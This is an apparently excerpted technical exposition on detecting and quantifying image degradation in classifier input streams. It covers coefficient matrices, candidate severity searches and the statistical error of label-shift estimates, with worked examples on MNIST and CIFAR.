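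It is harder to explain why no digit's threshold in the dictionary exceeds 0.98 and why all ten thresholds return to exactly 0.98 at the highest noise level. The first suggests that the researchers capped the search. The second would make sense if the rule compares each level with the next one up, since the highest level has no next one and would need a default, but the slides only say "adjacent".

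### Matching percentages

The simplest way to use these tables is to compare percentages, without equations. For each level, the system applies that level's thresholds to the window and computes the percentage of predictions above them in each class. It then compares the ten observed percentages with the ten expected ones and picks the level with the smallest total absolute difference as its estimate.

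The talk illustrates this with digits at a noise variance of 0.04. Its printed errors do not match those calculated from its printed percentages. The slide labels the errors as absolute sums, so the table below gives the recomputed sum over the ten classes and the average per class, all in percentage points.

| Candidate noise variance | Error printed in the talk | Recomputed sum | Recomputed average |
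|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 79.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.04 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 20.9 | 183.3 | 18.3 |
| 0.12 | 37.9 | 348.9 | 34.9 |
| 0.16 | 45.6 | 432.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.20 | 63.7 | 611.9 | 61.2 |

The recomputed error at 0.04 is exactly zero because the "observed" percentages match the expected ones in all ten classes to the last printed digit. Percentages from fresh images would almost never match this exactly, so the row was probably copied from the set-up table. The printed errors look like averages from a different batch, with percentages about 2.7 points higher than the expected row. Such a batch would be 2.7 points from the correct level, about 5.3 from the clean one, and about 21, 38, 46 and 64 from the rest, close to the errors on the slide.

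The method picks the right level with either the recomputed figures or the printed errors, but the recomputed figures make the choice look safer than it probably was. The clean candidate is 8.0 points behind the correct one in the recomputed figures and only 2.7 points behind in the printed errors.

A more serious weakness is that the expected percentages hold only for the class mix used in set-up. The system has to group images by predicted class because the true class is unknown. The group labelled "cat" contains real cats and misclassified dogs, and the predictions for those dogs are usually less confident. When dogs become more common, misclassified dogs make up more of the group and its percentage above the threshold falls, even though the images look the same as before.

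The foggy example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a threshold splits the images of each class as follows:

| Outcome | True cats | True dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "cat", above threshold | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Labelled "cat", below threshold | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Labelled "dog", above threshold | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Labelled "dog", below threshold | 0.04 | 0.21 |

With 500 cats and 500 dogs, the classifier labels 625 images "cat", and 400 + 30 = 430 of those labels clear the threshold. The table of expected percentages therefore lists 69% for "cat". If the window instead holds 100 cats and 900 dogs in the same fog, the classifier labels 95 + 270 = 365 images "cat", and 80 + 54 = 134 of those labels clear the threshold, or 37%. The percentage for "dog" barely changes, from 67% to 70%. A system that compares percentages would detect the drop for "cat" and might well report thicker fog.

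### The coefficient matrix

Tragoudas and colleagues handle uneven class mixes with the coefficient matrix, which is the confusion matrix of predictions above the threshold. In the foggy example, it consists of the table's two "above threshold" rows, so its columns are (0.80, 0.01) for cats and (0.06, 0.49) for dogs.

Building it takes the following steps for each type and level:

1. Run the classifier on the degraded labelled images.
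2. Compare each confidence with the threshold of the predicted class, and discard the prediction if it is not above it.
3. Tally the remaining predictions by predicted and true class.
4. Divide each column by the number of images of that class, including those whose predictions were discarded.

Step 2 has to use the predicted class because the stream provides no other. An image of a dog that the classifier labels "cat" must meet the threshold for "cat", both in set-up and in use.

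Step 4 is easy to get wrong because software that normalises a confusion matrix usually divides each column by its own total, which here leaves out the withheld predictions. The foggy columns would then become roughly (0.99, 0.01) and (0.11, 0.89), and because each sums to one, their totals could not be used to choose a level. With the correct divisor, which includes the withheld predictions, the columns sum to 0.81 and 0.55. The system withholds its predictions for the remaining 19% of cats and 45% of dogs, and these percentages identify the level.

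The matrix now copes with the window that misled the percentages. The 100 cats and 900 dogs produce 134 counted predictions of "cat" and 1 + 441 = 442 of "dog". The determinant is 0.80 × 0.49 − 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.3914, and the solution is

x₁ = (0.49 × 134 − 0.06 × 442) / 0.3914 = 100

x₂ = (0.80 × 442 − 0.01 × 134) / 0.3914 = 900

The total is 1,000, the number of images received, although the system counted only 576 predictions.

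Choosing thresholds involves a compromise that the rule of largest gaps does not directly address. A threshold of zero withholds no predictions and makes every total fit, while a threshold close to 1 withholds almost all of them and leaves too few to solve for the mix. At a noise variance of 0.20, only 7.5% of predictions of the digit 1 count toward the tally. The rule was made for comparing percentages one class at a time, but the solution of the linear system depends on all the columns together, so the best thresholds for it could be different.

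### How degradation changes the errors

Evidence from CIFAR-10 suggests that different types of image degradation lead to different mistakes, which is a reason to store separate matrices for each type. If all types led to the same mistakes, and these only became more frequent as the images got worse, one set of matrices ordered by overall error rate would be enough.

Islam and colleagues found that the type of corruption largely determines which labels the classifier predicts too often, and the level determines by how much. Strong noise often pushes predictions towards "frog", and blur often pushes them towards "cat". They use the term "attractor" for a class that the classifier wrongly assigns to images from many other classes. The table shows four of their more severe settings. Gain is the increase, in percentage points, in the share of images that receive the label.

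| Corruption | Level | Wrong labels | Attractor | Gain | Images with this label that truly belong to the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 3 | 49% | frog | 22 | 24% |
| Reduced contrast | 5 | 47% | cat | 19 | 26% |
| Pixelation | 5 | 58% | truck | 20 | 27% |
| Glass blur | 3 | 65% | frog | 30 | 20% |

Gaussian noise at level 3 and reduced contrast at level 5 lower accuracy by almost the same amount, but the noise makes the classifier predict "frog" too often, while the reduced contrast makes it predict "cat" too often. A system that stored only the contrast matrix would therefore misjudge the class mix in noisy images, however closely the severity matched. Blur tends to favour "cat", but glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels like frosted glass, favours "frog" and produces the largest gain in the table.

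These figures also give a rough estimate of some entries in the matrix. If a tenth of the images are frogs, as in the full CIFAR-10 collection, Gaussian noise raises the share of images labeled "frog" to about 32%. Actual frogs make up 24% of those, or nearly 8% of all images, so more than three-quarters of the frogs still get the right label. The rest of the images labeled "frog" come from the other nine classes. A clean matrix barely changes the counts, so using it here would give the estimate that frogs had become about three times as common. This is the same kind of false change in the class mix as in the foggy example, but larger.

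Some of the mistakes have visible causes. In one example from Islam and colleagues, lowering the contrast removes the details of a dog's fur and snout, leaving a dark outline that could easily be a cat. In another, a form of Poisson noise closes the open top of a handwritten 4, which then resembles a 9. Salt-and-pepper noise fills the gaps in a 5 until it looks like an 8. Such cases cast doubt on the assumption that a degraded image keeps its label. The stored matrix should still use the original label, because the system has to estimate how many fives were written, but some of these images no longer contain the information needed to tell the classes apart.

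The effect of a corruption also depends on the dataset. Brightness changes hardly alter the distribution of predicted labels on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST they make the classifier label many digits as 8, as salt-and-pepper noise does. Rotation tends to make it label them as 2. Confusion matrices therefore need to be measured separately for each dataset.

The frogs and cats don't belong in a table of expected errors for a new network, either. The labels came from a pool of four models: two convolutional networks, a vision transformer and CLIP, which was trained on images with captions. Islam and colleagues warn that other networks could produce other attractors. Their results are good evidence that the type of degradation matters, but weaker evidence about which classes any single network will confuse.

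Jang and Chung seem at first to have found the opposite, reporting similar patterns of confusion on clean images and on images with Gaussian noise, defocus blur or snow. In each case the network mixed up airplanes with ships, automobiles with trucks, and cats with dogs. Their method, DART, relies on this similarity. It learns to correct the errors using only clean training images, then applies the correction to corrupted ones.

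But Jang and Chung studied networks that adjust to the incoming images, not fixed classifiers. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the internal signals using a mean and a spread. These two values normally come from the training data and stay the same, but Jang and Chung's networks recalculate them from each incoming batch. This removes part of the effect of the corruption, and with balanced classes it raised the average accuracy at level 5 from 71.7% to 85.2%. It presumably also removes some of the differences between corruptions.

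The patterns were also strongest when some classes were far more common than others. With balanced classes, the paper found no significant pattern to correct. The similarity across corruptions came mostly from the effect of class imbalance within a batch on the recalculated values, so it doesn't justify storing a single matrix per level for an ordinary network.

Stored matrices may not remain accurate under this kind of adaptation, because once the network recalculates its normalisation, its prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch. The confusion matrix then changes with the class mix, and the proof that label shift leaves it unchanged no longer applies. When the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, the adapted network's average accuracy fell from 85.2% to 67.0%. In a harsher test, where the images arrived in blocks almost entirely of one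 class, it fell to 20.3%.

The fixed network's average accuracy stayed between 71% and 72% in both tests, although in the first test its accuracy rose from 51.6% to 59.6% for reduced contrast and fell from 68.8% to 63.6% for fog. A new class mix alone can cause changes like these, even when the matrices stay the same. An engineer who relies on stored matrices should therefore keep the normalisation values fixed, or otherwise make the predictions independent of the rest of the batch, even though the network will then make more mistakes on degraded images.

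## Choosing the severity level whose matrix fits the stream

Once the engineers have stored dozens of coefficient matrices, the system has to find the one that describes the current window. Tragoudas and colleagues do this using the total-count error, E = T − (x₁ + … + xₙ).

### The search

For each candidate matrix, the system counts the predictions above that candidate's thresholds, solves y = Ax and computes the error. It keeps the candidate whose error is smallest in absolute value, along with its class counts.

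The slides by Tragoudas and colleagues give the selection rule as "minimum estimation error", without an absolute value. Taken literally, this rule would make the method fail. A matrix for too severe a level implies too many images, so its error is negative, and the method would always choose the level with the most negative error. The researchers presumably meant the error closest to zero.

The search needs very little computing. Before deployment, the engineers can find n numbers u₁ to uₙ for each candidate such that Σᵢ uᵢAᵢⱼ = 1 for every class j. Multiplying each equation yᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ by uᵢ and adding them up then gives

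u₁y₁ + … + uₙyₙ = x₁ + … + xₙ

So uᵢ is the number of images that each counted prediction of class i represents. With ten classes, the system needs ten multiplications to find each candidate's error, and it solves for the full class mix only once, for the candidate it chooses.

### A worked example

Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier uses one confidence threshold for both classes at every level. The engineers have stored three coefficient matrices, with these entries:

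| Level | Cats counted as "cat" | Dogs counted as "dog" | Cats counted as "dog", and dogs as "cat" | Cats withheld | Dogs withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Heavy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A window of 1,000 moderately degraded images arrives, with 700 cats and 300 dogs. The expected counts are

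y₁ = 0.80 × 700 + 0.05 × 300 = 575

y₂ = 0.05 × 700 + 0.70 × 300 = 245

The system withholds the other 180 predictions. Solving with each matrix in turn gives:

| Candidate | Cats | Dogs | Total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 596.3 | 254.3 | 850.6 | 149.4 |
| Moderate | 700.0 | 300.0 | 1,000.0 | 0.0 |
| Heavy | 893.5 | 389.1 | 1,282.6 | −282.6 |

On clean images the network would rarely be unsure, so the clean matrix implies that the 820 counted predictions came from about 851 images. On heavily degraded images it would be unsure much more often, so the estimate rises to about 1,283 images. Only the moderate matrix gives the right total, and it also gives the right class mix. With that matrix, each counted "cat" represents 1.166 images and each counted "dog" represents 1.345.

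In a real window the counts vary by chance, so even the right candidate's error is not exactly zero.

### Why the system has to withhold predictions

Without thresholds, the search cannot work. Each column of A then sums to one, so every uᵢ is 1 and every invertible candidate, right or wrong, has an error of zero.

Counting equations and unknowns leads to the same conclusion. The n class counts and the severity level make n + 1 unknowns. Without thresholds, the n prediction counts give only n equations, and T adds nothing because it is their sum. When the system uses thresholds to withhold some predictions, the counts no longer add up to T, so T provides the remaining equation.

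In the example, the share of predictions that clear the threshold is enough to identify the severity level. Whatever the class mix, the share is between 95% and 97% on clean images, between 75% and 85% on moderately degraded ones and between 50% and 70% on heavily degraded ones, so the ranges never overlap. The share is also enough if all columns of each matrix have the same sum, because the class mix then has no effect on it.

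The percentage of predictions above the threshold is not always enough to identify the severity level, because it also depends on the class mix. In the MNIST results of Tragoudas and colleagues, this percentage ranges from 76.8% for the digit 9 to 95.4% for the digit 0 at a noise variance of 0.04. At 0.08, it ranges from 43.7% to 86.0%. A window in which 80% of predictions clear the threshold could therefore have either level of noise, and the system has to solve for the class mix to tell them apart.

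### When only one level fits

A system with as many equations as unknowns can still have more than one solution. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) explains that if both the labels and the features can change freely, no method can recover the change from unlabelled data. The images in a stream could look exactly like the old ones while their true labels were arbitrary. The paper therefore assumes that the shift has a restricted form. The candidate search must likewise assume that one of the stored matrices describes the stream.

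Even then, two candidates may fit equally well. It is easiest to see when they can't in the case of diagonal matrices, where no counted prediction is ever wrong. Let aⱼ(s) be the share of class-j predictions that clear a shared threshold at severity s, and suppose this share falls with severity for every class. If the true level is r, the system counts yⱼ = aⱼ(r)xⱼ predictions of class j, and a candidate at level s turns them into

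estimated xⱼ = (aⱼ(r) / aⱼ(s)) × xⱼ

If s is milder than r, every ratio is below one, so the candidate implies too few images of every class and its error is positive. If s is more severe, every ratio is above one and the error is negative. The error is zero only at the true level. It falls steadily from the mildest candidate to the most severe, so when the true level lies between two stored ones, the error changes sign between them.

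For matrices with errors off the diagonal, engineers can check each pair of levels in advance. Let A be the candidate and B the matrix that really describes the stream, both measured with A's thresholds. For each real image of class j, the candidate implies rⱼ = Σᵢ uᵢBᵢⱼ images, so

E = (1 − r₁)x₁ + … + (1 − rₙ)xₙ

If the rⱼ are all below one or all above one, the error is nonzero for every class mix. In the cat-and-dog example with a moderate stream, the clean candidate implies 0.877 images per cat and 0.789 per dog, and the heavy candidate implies 1.152 and 1.587. With 1,000 images, the clean candidate's error is between 123 and 211 for any mix of cats and dogs, and the heavy candidate's is between −587 and −152, so only chance variation could make either look like the right level.

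The MNIST tables pass a rough version of this check for noise of variance 0.04. For all ten digits, the percentage above the threshold is lower than expected on clean images and higher than expected at each of the four stronger noise levels. This holds even for the digit 1 at a variance of 0.16, where the expected percentage is unusually high at 56.4%. At a variance of 0.04, 98.5% of predictions are above the same threshold. The check is rough because the percentages are for predicted classes rather than true classes.

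How clearly the right level stands out still depends on the digits in the window. If we ignore misread digits, 1,000 zeros at a variance of 0.04 would give an error of about 39 for the clean candidate, zero for the right one, and about −110 for the next level up, 0.08. With 1,000 nines, the errors would be about 198, zero, and −756. It therefore takes a much smaller disturbance to make the clean candidate fit best with zeros than with nines.

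### Ties between types of degradation

The check fails when one candidate keeps more confident predictions of some classes and another keeps more of the others. Take two diagonal matrices, one with entries 0.9 and 0.6 and the other with 0.6 and 0.9. With 400 cats and 600 dogs, the first gives counts of

0.9 × 400 = 360 and 0.6 × 600 = 360

With 600 cats and 400 dogs, the second gives

0.6 × 600 = 360 and 0.9 × 400 = 360

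Both candidates imply exactly 1,000 images, so both errors are zero. A larger window would not help, because the expected counts themselves are identical.

Two levels of the same noise are unlikely to behave like this, since more noise usually makes the network less confident about every class. But two types of degradation could easily do so, for example if blur obscured cats more than dogs and noise did the reverse.

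There is also a more general problem with identifying the type. If both the type and its severity are unknown, there are n + 2 unknowns and still only n + 1 equations. Often, then, some level of the wrong type will fit. Return to the moderate window with counts of 575 and 245, and suppose the engineers have also stored two matrices for blur:

| Blur candidate | Diagonal entries | Off-diagonal entries | Total | Error |
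|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.83, 0.87 | 0.03 | 941.5 | 58.5 |
| Stronger | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.05 | 1,059.2 | −59.2 |

Neither level of blur fits as well as the correct matrix, but the error changes sign between them, so a level about halfway between would fit almost perfectly. If the engineers stored more levels to measure severity more finely, they would also be more likely to store one that matched a stream of the wrong type. The estimated class mix would be less affected, at roughly 740 cats and 260 dogs for the halfway level instead of 700 and 300.

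### Candidates with the right total and an impossible mix

A candidate matrix can also imply the correct total number of images but a negative number for one class. Suppose the window contains 1,000 moderately degraded cats and no dogs, so the counts are 800 and 50. A candidate with columns (0.70, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.40) implies 1,167 cats and −167 dogs, which add up to exactly 1,000.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives a geometric account of such cases for ordinary confusion matrices. Since the real class shares are never negative and add up to one, the predicted shares must be a weighted average of the matrix's columns, which places them in the columns' convex hull. If the predicted shares fall outside this hull, no valid set of class shares fits them.

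Coefficient matrices can be drawn the same way. With two classes, each candidate is a line segment on a graph whose axes are the shares of images counted as "cat" and as "dog". The segment joins the two columns of the matrix, and every valid class mix is a point on it. The total-count error is zero along the straight line through the segment, even beyond its ends, where one of the class counts is negative. In the tie above, the two segments cross at (0.36, 0.36).

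The search should therefore reject any candidate with a clearly negative class count, however good its total. The slides don't mention such a check.

The system must choose a level before it applies any repair that forces the class counts to add up to T, such as the rescaling that *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) lists. It must also choose a level before using two of the solvers in Bunse's table of multi-class methods, the constrained solver and one that passes the estimates through a softmax function. The pseudo-inverse, which picks the smallest of the solutions with the least mismatch, does not constrain the total.

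The pseudo-inverse is also useful when degradation is extreme. In the experiments of Tragoudas and colleagues, the scale for salt-and-pepper noise runs up to p = 1, where the noise affects every pixel. If nothing of the digit remains, the network's output no longer depends on the true class, so all the columns of the matrix are the same and it has no inverse. The counts contain no information about the class mix, but they can still be used to find the total. The pseudo-inverse would return equal numbers of every digit, with the correct sum. The system could report the noise level but should not report a class mix.

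### Would several thresholds help?

When the system withholds a prediction, it ignores which class the network predicted. In the tie above, this is the whole problem. Every counted prediction was right, and if the withheld ones were right too, a simple count of all predictions would have revealed the true mix. Counting the low-confidence predictions separately gives:

| Prediction | First matrix, 400 cats and 600 dogs | Second matrix, 600 cats and 400 dogs |
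|---|---|---|
| "Cat", above threshold | 360 | 360 |
| "Cat", below threshold | 40 | 240 |
| "Dog", above threshold | 360 | 360 |
| "Dog", below threshold | 240 | 40 |

Breaking the tie requires no new threshold. There are now 2n counts from which to estimate the n class counts and the severity level. For ten classes, that gives 20 equations in 11 unknowns. Each additional threshold per class adds n more counts.

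The extra counts help because they can make it possible to tell two candidate matrices apart. Garg and colleagues proved that, for a single known matrix, the class mix is unique if the columns are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. Their proof covers any way of grouping the network's outputs, including by confidence. The same reasoning extends to two candidates. If all 2n columns of the two matrices together are linearly independent, no mix under one can produce the same counts as any mix under the other. Matrices with n rows cannot meet this condition, but matrices with 2n rows can.

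With more equations than unknowns, an exact solution will rarely exist, so the system would look for the closest fit. Bunse and Morik describe a weighted least-squares version that divides each group's mismatch by its expected random spread, which for counts is about the square root of the count. A mismatch of 20 is therefore much more serious in a group of 25 predictions than in a group of 2,500. The system would choose the candidate with the smallest remaining mismatch instead of the smallest total-count error. The extra equations would also help distinguish types of degradation, and a poor fit for every candidate would suggest that none of them describes the stream.

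The extra detail, however, requires more labelled data. If the 7,500 set-up images of Tragoudas and colleagues are spread evenly over ten classes, each column has 750 images. Splitting predictions at one threshold gives 20 entries per column. Ten confidence bands would give 100 entries, averaging 7.5 images each, and many would be empty or nearly empty.

Some related methods already use many confidence bands by comparing histograms of the network's probabilities, usually one per class. Moreo, González and del Coz (2023), in *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification*, argue that this works poorly with many classes because separate histograms don't record how the probabilities of different classes vary together. They instead model the whole list of probabilities with a smooth density. Their method estimates the class mix under label shift, so to find a severity level, engineers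 would have to store such a density for each class at every candidate level.

Keeping the predicted classes of the withheld images seems the best first step for the candidate search. It only doubles the number of entries and uses information the system already has.

### Correcting underestimates

Real degradation rarely matches a stored level exactly. When it falls between two levels, choosing the one with the smallest absolute error tends to favour the milder level. Suppose the cat-and-dog stream is halfway between clean and moderate, so its matrix has diagonal entries of 0.88 for cats and 0.82 for dogs, and off-diagonal entries of 0.03. With 700 cats and 300 dogs, the classifier predicts 625 cats and 267 dogs. The clean candidate's error is 75 and the moderate candidate's is −88, so the system reports that the images are clean.

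The bias comes from dividing by the shares of confident predictions. These shares are smaller at severe levels, so a candidate that is too severe overshoots the total by more than an equally distant candidate that is too mild undershoots it. Drawing a straight line between the two errors would be more accurate here, and that line crosses zero 46% of the way from clean to moderate.

Tragoudas and colleagues consider underestimating severity potentially harmful, while overestimating it can raise false alarms. To correct for underestimation, they take the initial estimate and look up the strongest degradation that could have produced it. In the slides, they explain this correction using MNIST digits with Gaussian noise, before introducing uneven class mixes.

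The correction needs trial runs in which the true level is known. For each estimate, the engineers record the highest true level that led to it. For example, if noise variances of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11 all led to an estimate of 0.10, the system would replace every estimate of 0.10 with 0.11. The corrected estimate would be right for the highest of the three variances and too high for the other two.

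The correction leaves estimates of zero unchanged. In the MNIST trials, noise with a variance as high as 0.02 could still lead to an estimate of zero, but raising all such estimates to 0.02 would mean reporting noise in every clean stream. The correction can also set other low estimates to zero. Otherwise, if a variance of 0.01 led to an estimate of 0.01 but a variance of 0.02 led to zero, the system would raise an alarm for the weaker noise and miss the stronger. To prevent this, the researchers find the highest estimate produced by any true level below 0.02 and set all estimates up to that value to zero. In their trials this value was itself zero, so this step changed no estimates.

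The correction therefore leaves very weak noise undetected and errs toward overestimating everything else. This is sensible if missing a failing camera is worse than inspecting a healthy one. But the correction depends on the trial runs covering the conditions of use. A different class mix could change which true levels lead to a given estimate, and the slides don't explain whether or how the researchers adapted the correction for uneven mixes.

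### Tests on digits and photographs

Tragoudas and colleagues first tested the simpler method, which compares percentages and assumes the class mix is the same as in set-up. They used 7,500 MNIST images for set-up and 2,500 for testing, with 20 levels each of Gaussian, Poisson and salt-and-pepper noise.

They then tested the version with coefficient matrices on streams with uneven class mixes:

| Dataset | Network | Degradations | Levels of each | Class mixes per level |
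|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | digit classifier | Gaussian, Poisson and salt-and-pepper noise | 5 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | snow, fog and shadow | 5 | 5 |

This makes 75 combinations of degradation, level and mix for each dataset, again with 7,500 images for setup. The slides plot the estimated level against the actual level but don't tabulate the errors or list the class mixes. The researchers conclude that the method detected degradation 100% of the time and estimated its level with high accuracy. In their summary of the talk, they add that the estimates are especially accurate when the degradation seriously affects the network's performance.

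If detection means an estimate above zero, the detection rate cannot have been 100% for the finest noise levels, because variances up to 0.02 could lead to an estimate of zero. A rate of 100% is more plausible for the tests with five levels, where the weakest Gaussian noise had a variance of 0.04. The slides also give no false-alarm rate for clean streams, which matters because a detector that always reported degradation would also have a detection rate of 100%.

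Strong degradation is also not especially hard to detect. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) monitored a single number per image, the entropy of the network's probabilities, which is high when the network is unsure. The researchers tested a ResNet-20 on all 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C at the highest level, using ten random splits of the images, for 150 trials in total. With 50 clean images for comparison, their main method detected 80% of the shifts within 20 new images. With 20 clean images, it needed 28 new images to reach the same rate. The method did not estimate how severe the corruption was, which is the harder task and the main reason to use the candidate search.

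The plots of Tragoudas and colleagues are more relevant to that task, but the tests seem to have used only degradations for which a matrix was available, since the axes for the actual and estimated values show the same five levels. Estimating one of these levels is easier than estimating a level between two stored ones. Each type of degradation also has its own plot, and there is no count of how often the system mistook one type for another. Identifying the type is one of the talk's stated objectives, but the plots could look just as good if the researchers had given the system the right type in advance.

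The slides include no comparison with other methods either. For Gaussian noise, they cite a 2021 method by Kokil and Pratap that estimates the noise level in natural images directly from image features. It would be a useful baseline because it needs neither a classifier nor a class mix. The researchers knew of no earlier method for estimating the magnitude of other kinds of degradation, so their results for snow, fog and shadow are the more original part of the work.

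Senarathna, Tragoudas and colleagues (2023) published a preliminary version of the work as *Detection and Quantization of Data Drift in Image Classification Neural Networks*, a five-page paper in the proceedings of a conference on network switching and routing.

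## How many images the estimate needs, and how wrong it can be

The estimated class mix has two sources of random error. The stored matrix comes from a limited number of labelled images, so its entries differ a little from the classifier's true rates. The counts come from a limited window, so they vary around the values expected from those rates. A longer window reduces only the error in the counts. The error in the matrix is the same in every window, so averaging a year of estimates would not remove it.

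### Two classes

Take two classes with recalls r₁ and r₂, and no withheld predictions. If the classifier assigns a share q of the window to class 1, the formula of Rogan and Gladen estimates the true share p by adding a constant to q and dividing by r₁ + r₂ − 1. In a window of T independent images, the standard error of q is √(q(1 − q)/T), so that of p is

SE(p) = √(q(1 − q)/T) / (r₁ + r₂ − 1)

With 1,000 images and an observed share of one half, this gives:

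| Recall of both classes | Divisor | Standard error | 95% interval | Images needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 47% to 53% | 1,000 |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.040 | 42% to 58% | about 5,100 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.158 | 19% to 81% | 81,000 |

The estimate is therefore noisiest when the images are most degraded, which is also when a user most needs it.

The formula treats the window as a random sample from a longer stream. An estimate of only what was in the window is less uncertain, because only the classifier's mistakes are then random. The standard error falls from 0.018 to 0.008 at a recall of 0.95, but barely changes at 0.55.

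Errors in the matrix add to this. If the engineers measured the recalls on N₁ and N₂ labelled images, then for small errors

SE(p)² ≈ [q(1 − q)/T + p²r₁(1 − r₁)/N₁ + (1 − p)²r₂(1 − r₂)/N₂] / (r₁ + r₂ − 1)²

Suppose both recalls are 0.70, the classes are equally common, and each column of the confusion matrix is estimated from 750 images. Sampling error in the matrix then raises the standard error for a window of 1,000 images from 0.040 to 0.049, and the standard error would not fall below 0.030 however many images the window contained.

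Errors in the column with the larger factor, p² or (1 − p)², matter more. If only 5% of the images are cats, an error in the recall for dogs shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the recall for cats. Estimating a rare class's share of the images therefore requires accurate recall measurements for the common classes that the classifier confuses with it.

### More than two classes

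With more classes, some changes in the mix are easy to detect and others are hard. Suppose fog reduces a classifier's recall to 0.55 for both cats and dogs. The classifier confuses them only with each other and still recognises every truck. In a window of 250 cats, 250 dogs and 500 trucks, the estimated number of trucks and the estimated total of cats and dogs are exactly right, but the estimated number of cats has a standard error of about 112.

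The smallest singular value of the matrix A, σₘᵢₙ, is the smallest ratio of ‖Ad‖ to ‖d‖ for any nonzero vector d. A change d in the class mix therefore changes the predicted shares by at least σₘᵢₙ‖d‖. If the predicted shares are off by e, the estimated mix can be off by as much as ‖e‖/σₘᵢₙ. For two classes with the same recall r, σₘᵢₙ is 2r − 1, the divisor in the table above.

Engineers can compute σₘᵢₙ from labelled data alone, before deployment. Lipton and colleagues suggest using it to choose between classifiers. In their MNIST example, a network trained for five passes had a larger σₘᵢₙ than the same network after one pass, and detected label shift better. When σₘᵢₙ is below a chosen cut-off, their correction algorithm sets every weight to 1, which assumes that the mix has not changed. That is a safe default for retraining a classifier, but a monitoring system would do better to give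 no estimate of the mix, since users would take "no change" for a finding.

### The finite-sample bound

Lipton and colleagues also proved a bound that covers both sources of error. It concerns the weights w, the ratios of new to old class shares. With N labelled images, a window of T images and n classes, there is a constant c such that

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σₘᵢₙ²) × (‖w‖² log N / N + n log T / T)

with probability at least 1 − 3nN⁻¹⁰ − 2nT⁻¹⁰, provided that N > 80 log N / σₘᵢₙ². The proof gives c = 80.

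The term with N comes from errors in the matrix, and the term with T from errors in the counts. Apart from the logarithms, each term in the squared error is inversely proportional to its number of images, so halving the error takes about four times as many images. Increasing only N or only T eventually stops helping.

Large shifts need more images because they increase the factor ‖w‖². *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) gives an example from nuImages, a collection of photographs taken from cars. Trailers made up 0.15% of the larger objects in Singapore and 3.8% in Boston, which gives them a weight of about 26. That class alone adds about 670 to ‖w‖², which would total 15 across all 15 classes if nothing had changed. Because of this factor, Lipton and colleagues recommend using equal numbers of labelled images per class whenever engineers can choose.

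Here σₘᵢₙ is computed from C, whose entries are shares of all labelled images, so it is smaller than for a matrix whose columns sum to one. A perfect classifier with ten equally common classes has a σₘᵢₙ of 0.1. Even then, the condition on N requires more than 91,000 labelled images. With 100,000 labelled images, 100,000 unlabelled images and no shift, the bound allows a squared error of 18, while the actual squared error would be about 0.002. The bound shows how the error depends on the classifier and the data, but it is far too loose for choosing a window length.

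### Pulling the estimate towards the old mix

One remedy is to prefer mixes close to the old one unless the data strongly contradict them. Regularised Learning under Label Shifts (RLLS), a method from 2019, chooses the weights that minimise

‖Cw − q‖² + λ‖w − 1‖²

where q is now the list of predicted shares and λ sets the strength of the pull.

Regularisation makes the estimate understate real changes in the class mix, which is easiest to see with class shares instead of weights. If the matrix multiplies a change in the mix by s, the regularised estimate retains a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of that change. With two classes and λ = 0.01, the fraction is 99% at a recall of 0.95 and 94% at 0.70, but only 50% at 0.55. At 0.55, regularisation halves both the standard error and the estimated change, so if cats go from 50% to 80% of the stream, the estimate averages 65%. The penalty also pulls each candidate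 matrix's total towards T, which weakens the evidence about severity, so the system should choose a severity level before regularising.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* tested the idea by using the estimated weights to correct predictions on balanced test sets, from networks trained with a few very common classes and many rare ones. On ImageNet, accuracy was 34.3% without correction, 30.8% with weights from plain inversion, and 34.7% with weights from RLLS. When the network was trained on balanced CIFAR-100 data and the test set was uneven, both methods gave an accuracy of about 68.0%.

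### Soft matrices and valid mixes

With 50 labelled images of a class, each entry in its column of a hard matrix must be a multiple of 2%, and many will be zero. A soft matrix suffers less from this, because every image contributes something to every entry. The same paper compared the two kinds, using 50 validation images per class for CIFAR-100. It also tried restricting the answer to valid mixes, by searching for the non-negative shares, adding up to one, that make the observed predictions most probable. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test sets, without recalibration:

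| Source of the estimated mix | CIFAR-100 | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.7% | 25.1% | 34.3% |
| Hard matrix, inverted | 21.4% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| Soft matrix, inverted | 26.6% | 19.8% | 23.9% |
| Hard matrix, valid mixes only | 33.0% | 27.8% | 33.6% |
| Soft matrix, valid mixes only | 33.5% | 28.5% | 35.9% |
| True mix | 34.1% | 33.0% | 37.3% |

Inverting a noisy confusion matrix gave lower accuracy than ignoring the shift. Soft matrices helped, but restricting the estimate to valid class mixes helped much more. Accuracy is only an indirect measure of how good the estimated mix is, though. Inverting for class weights solves the same equations as inverting for class shares, but it lost far less accuracy on ImageNet, so part of the loss must come from how the experiment applied the estimates.

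Both remedies force every candidate's total to T, so they too can be applied only after the system has chosen a severity level. A soft matrix could also help choose the level if it averaged only the probabilities of predictions that clear the threshold.

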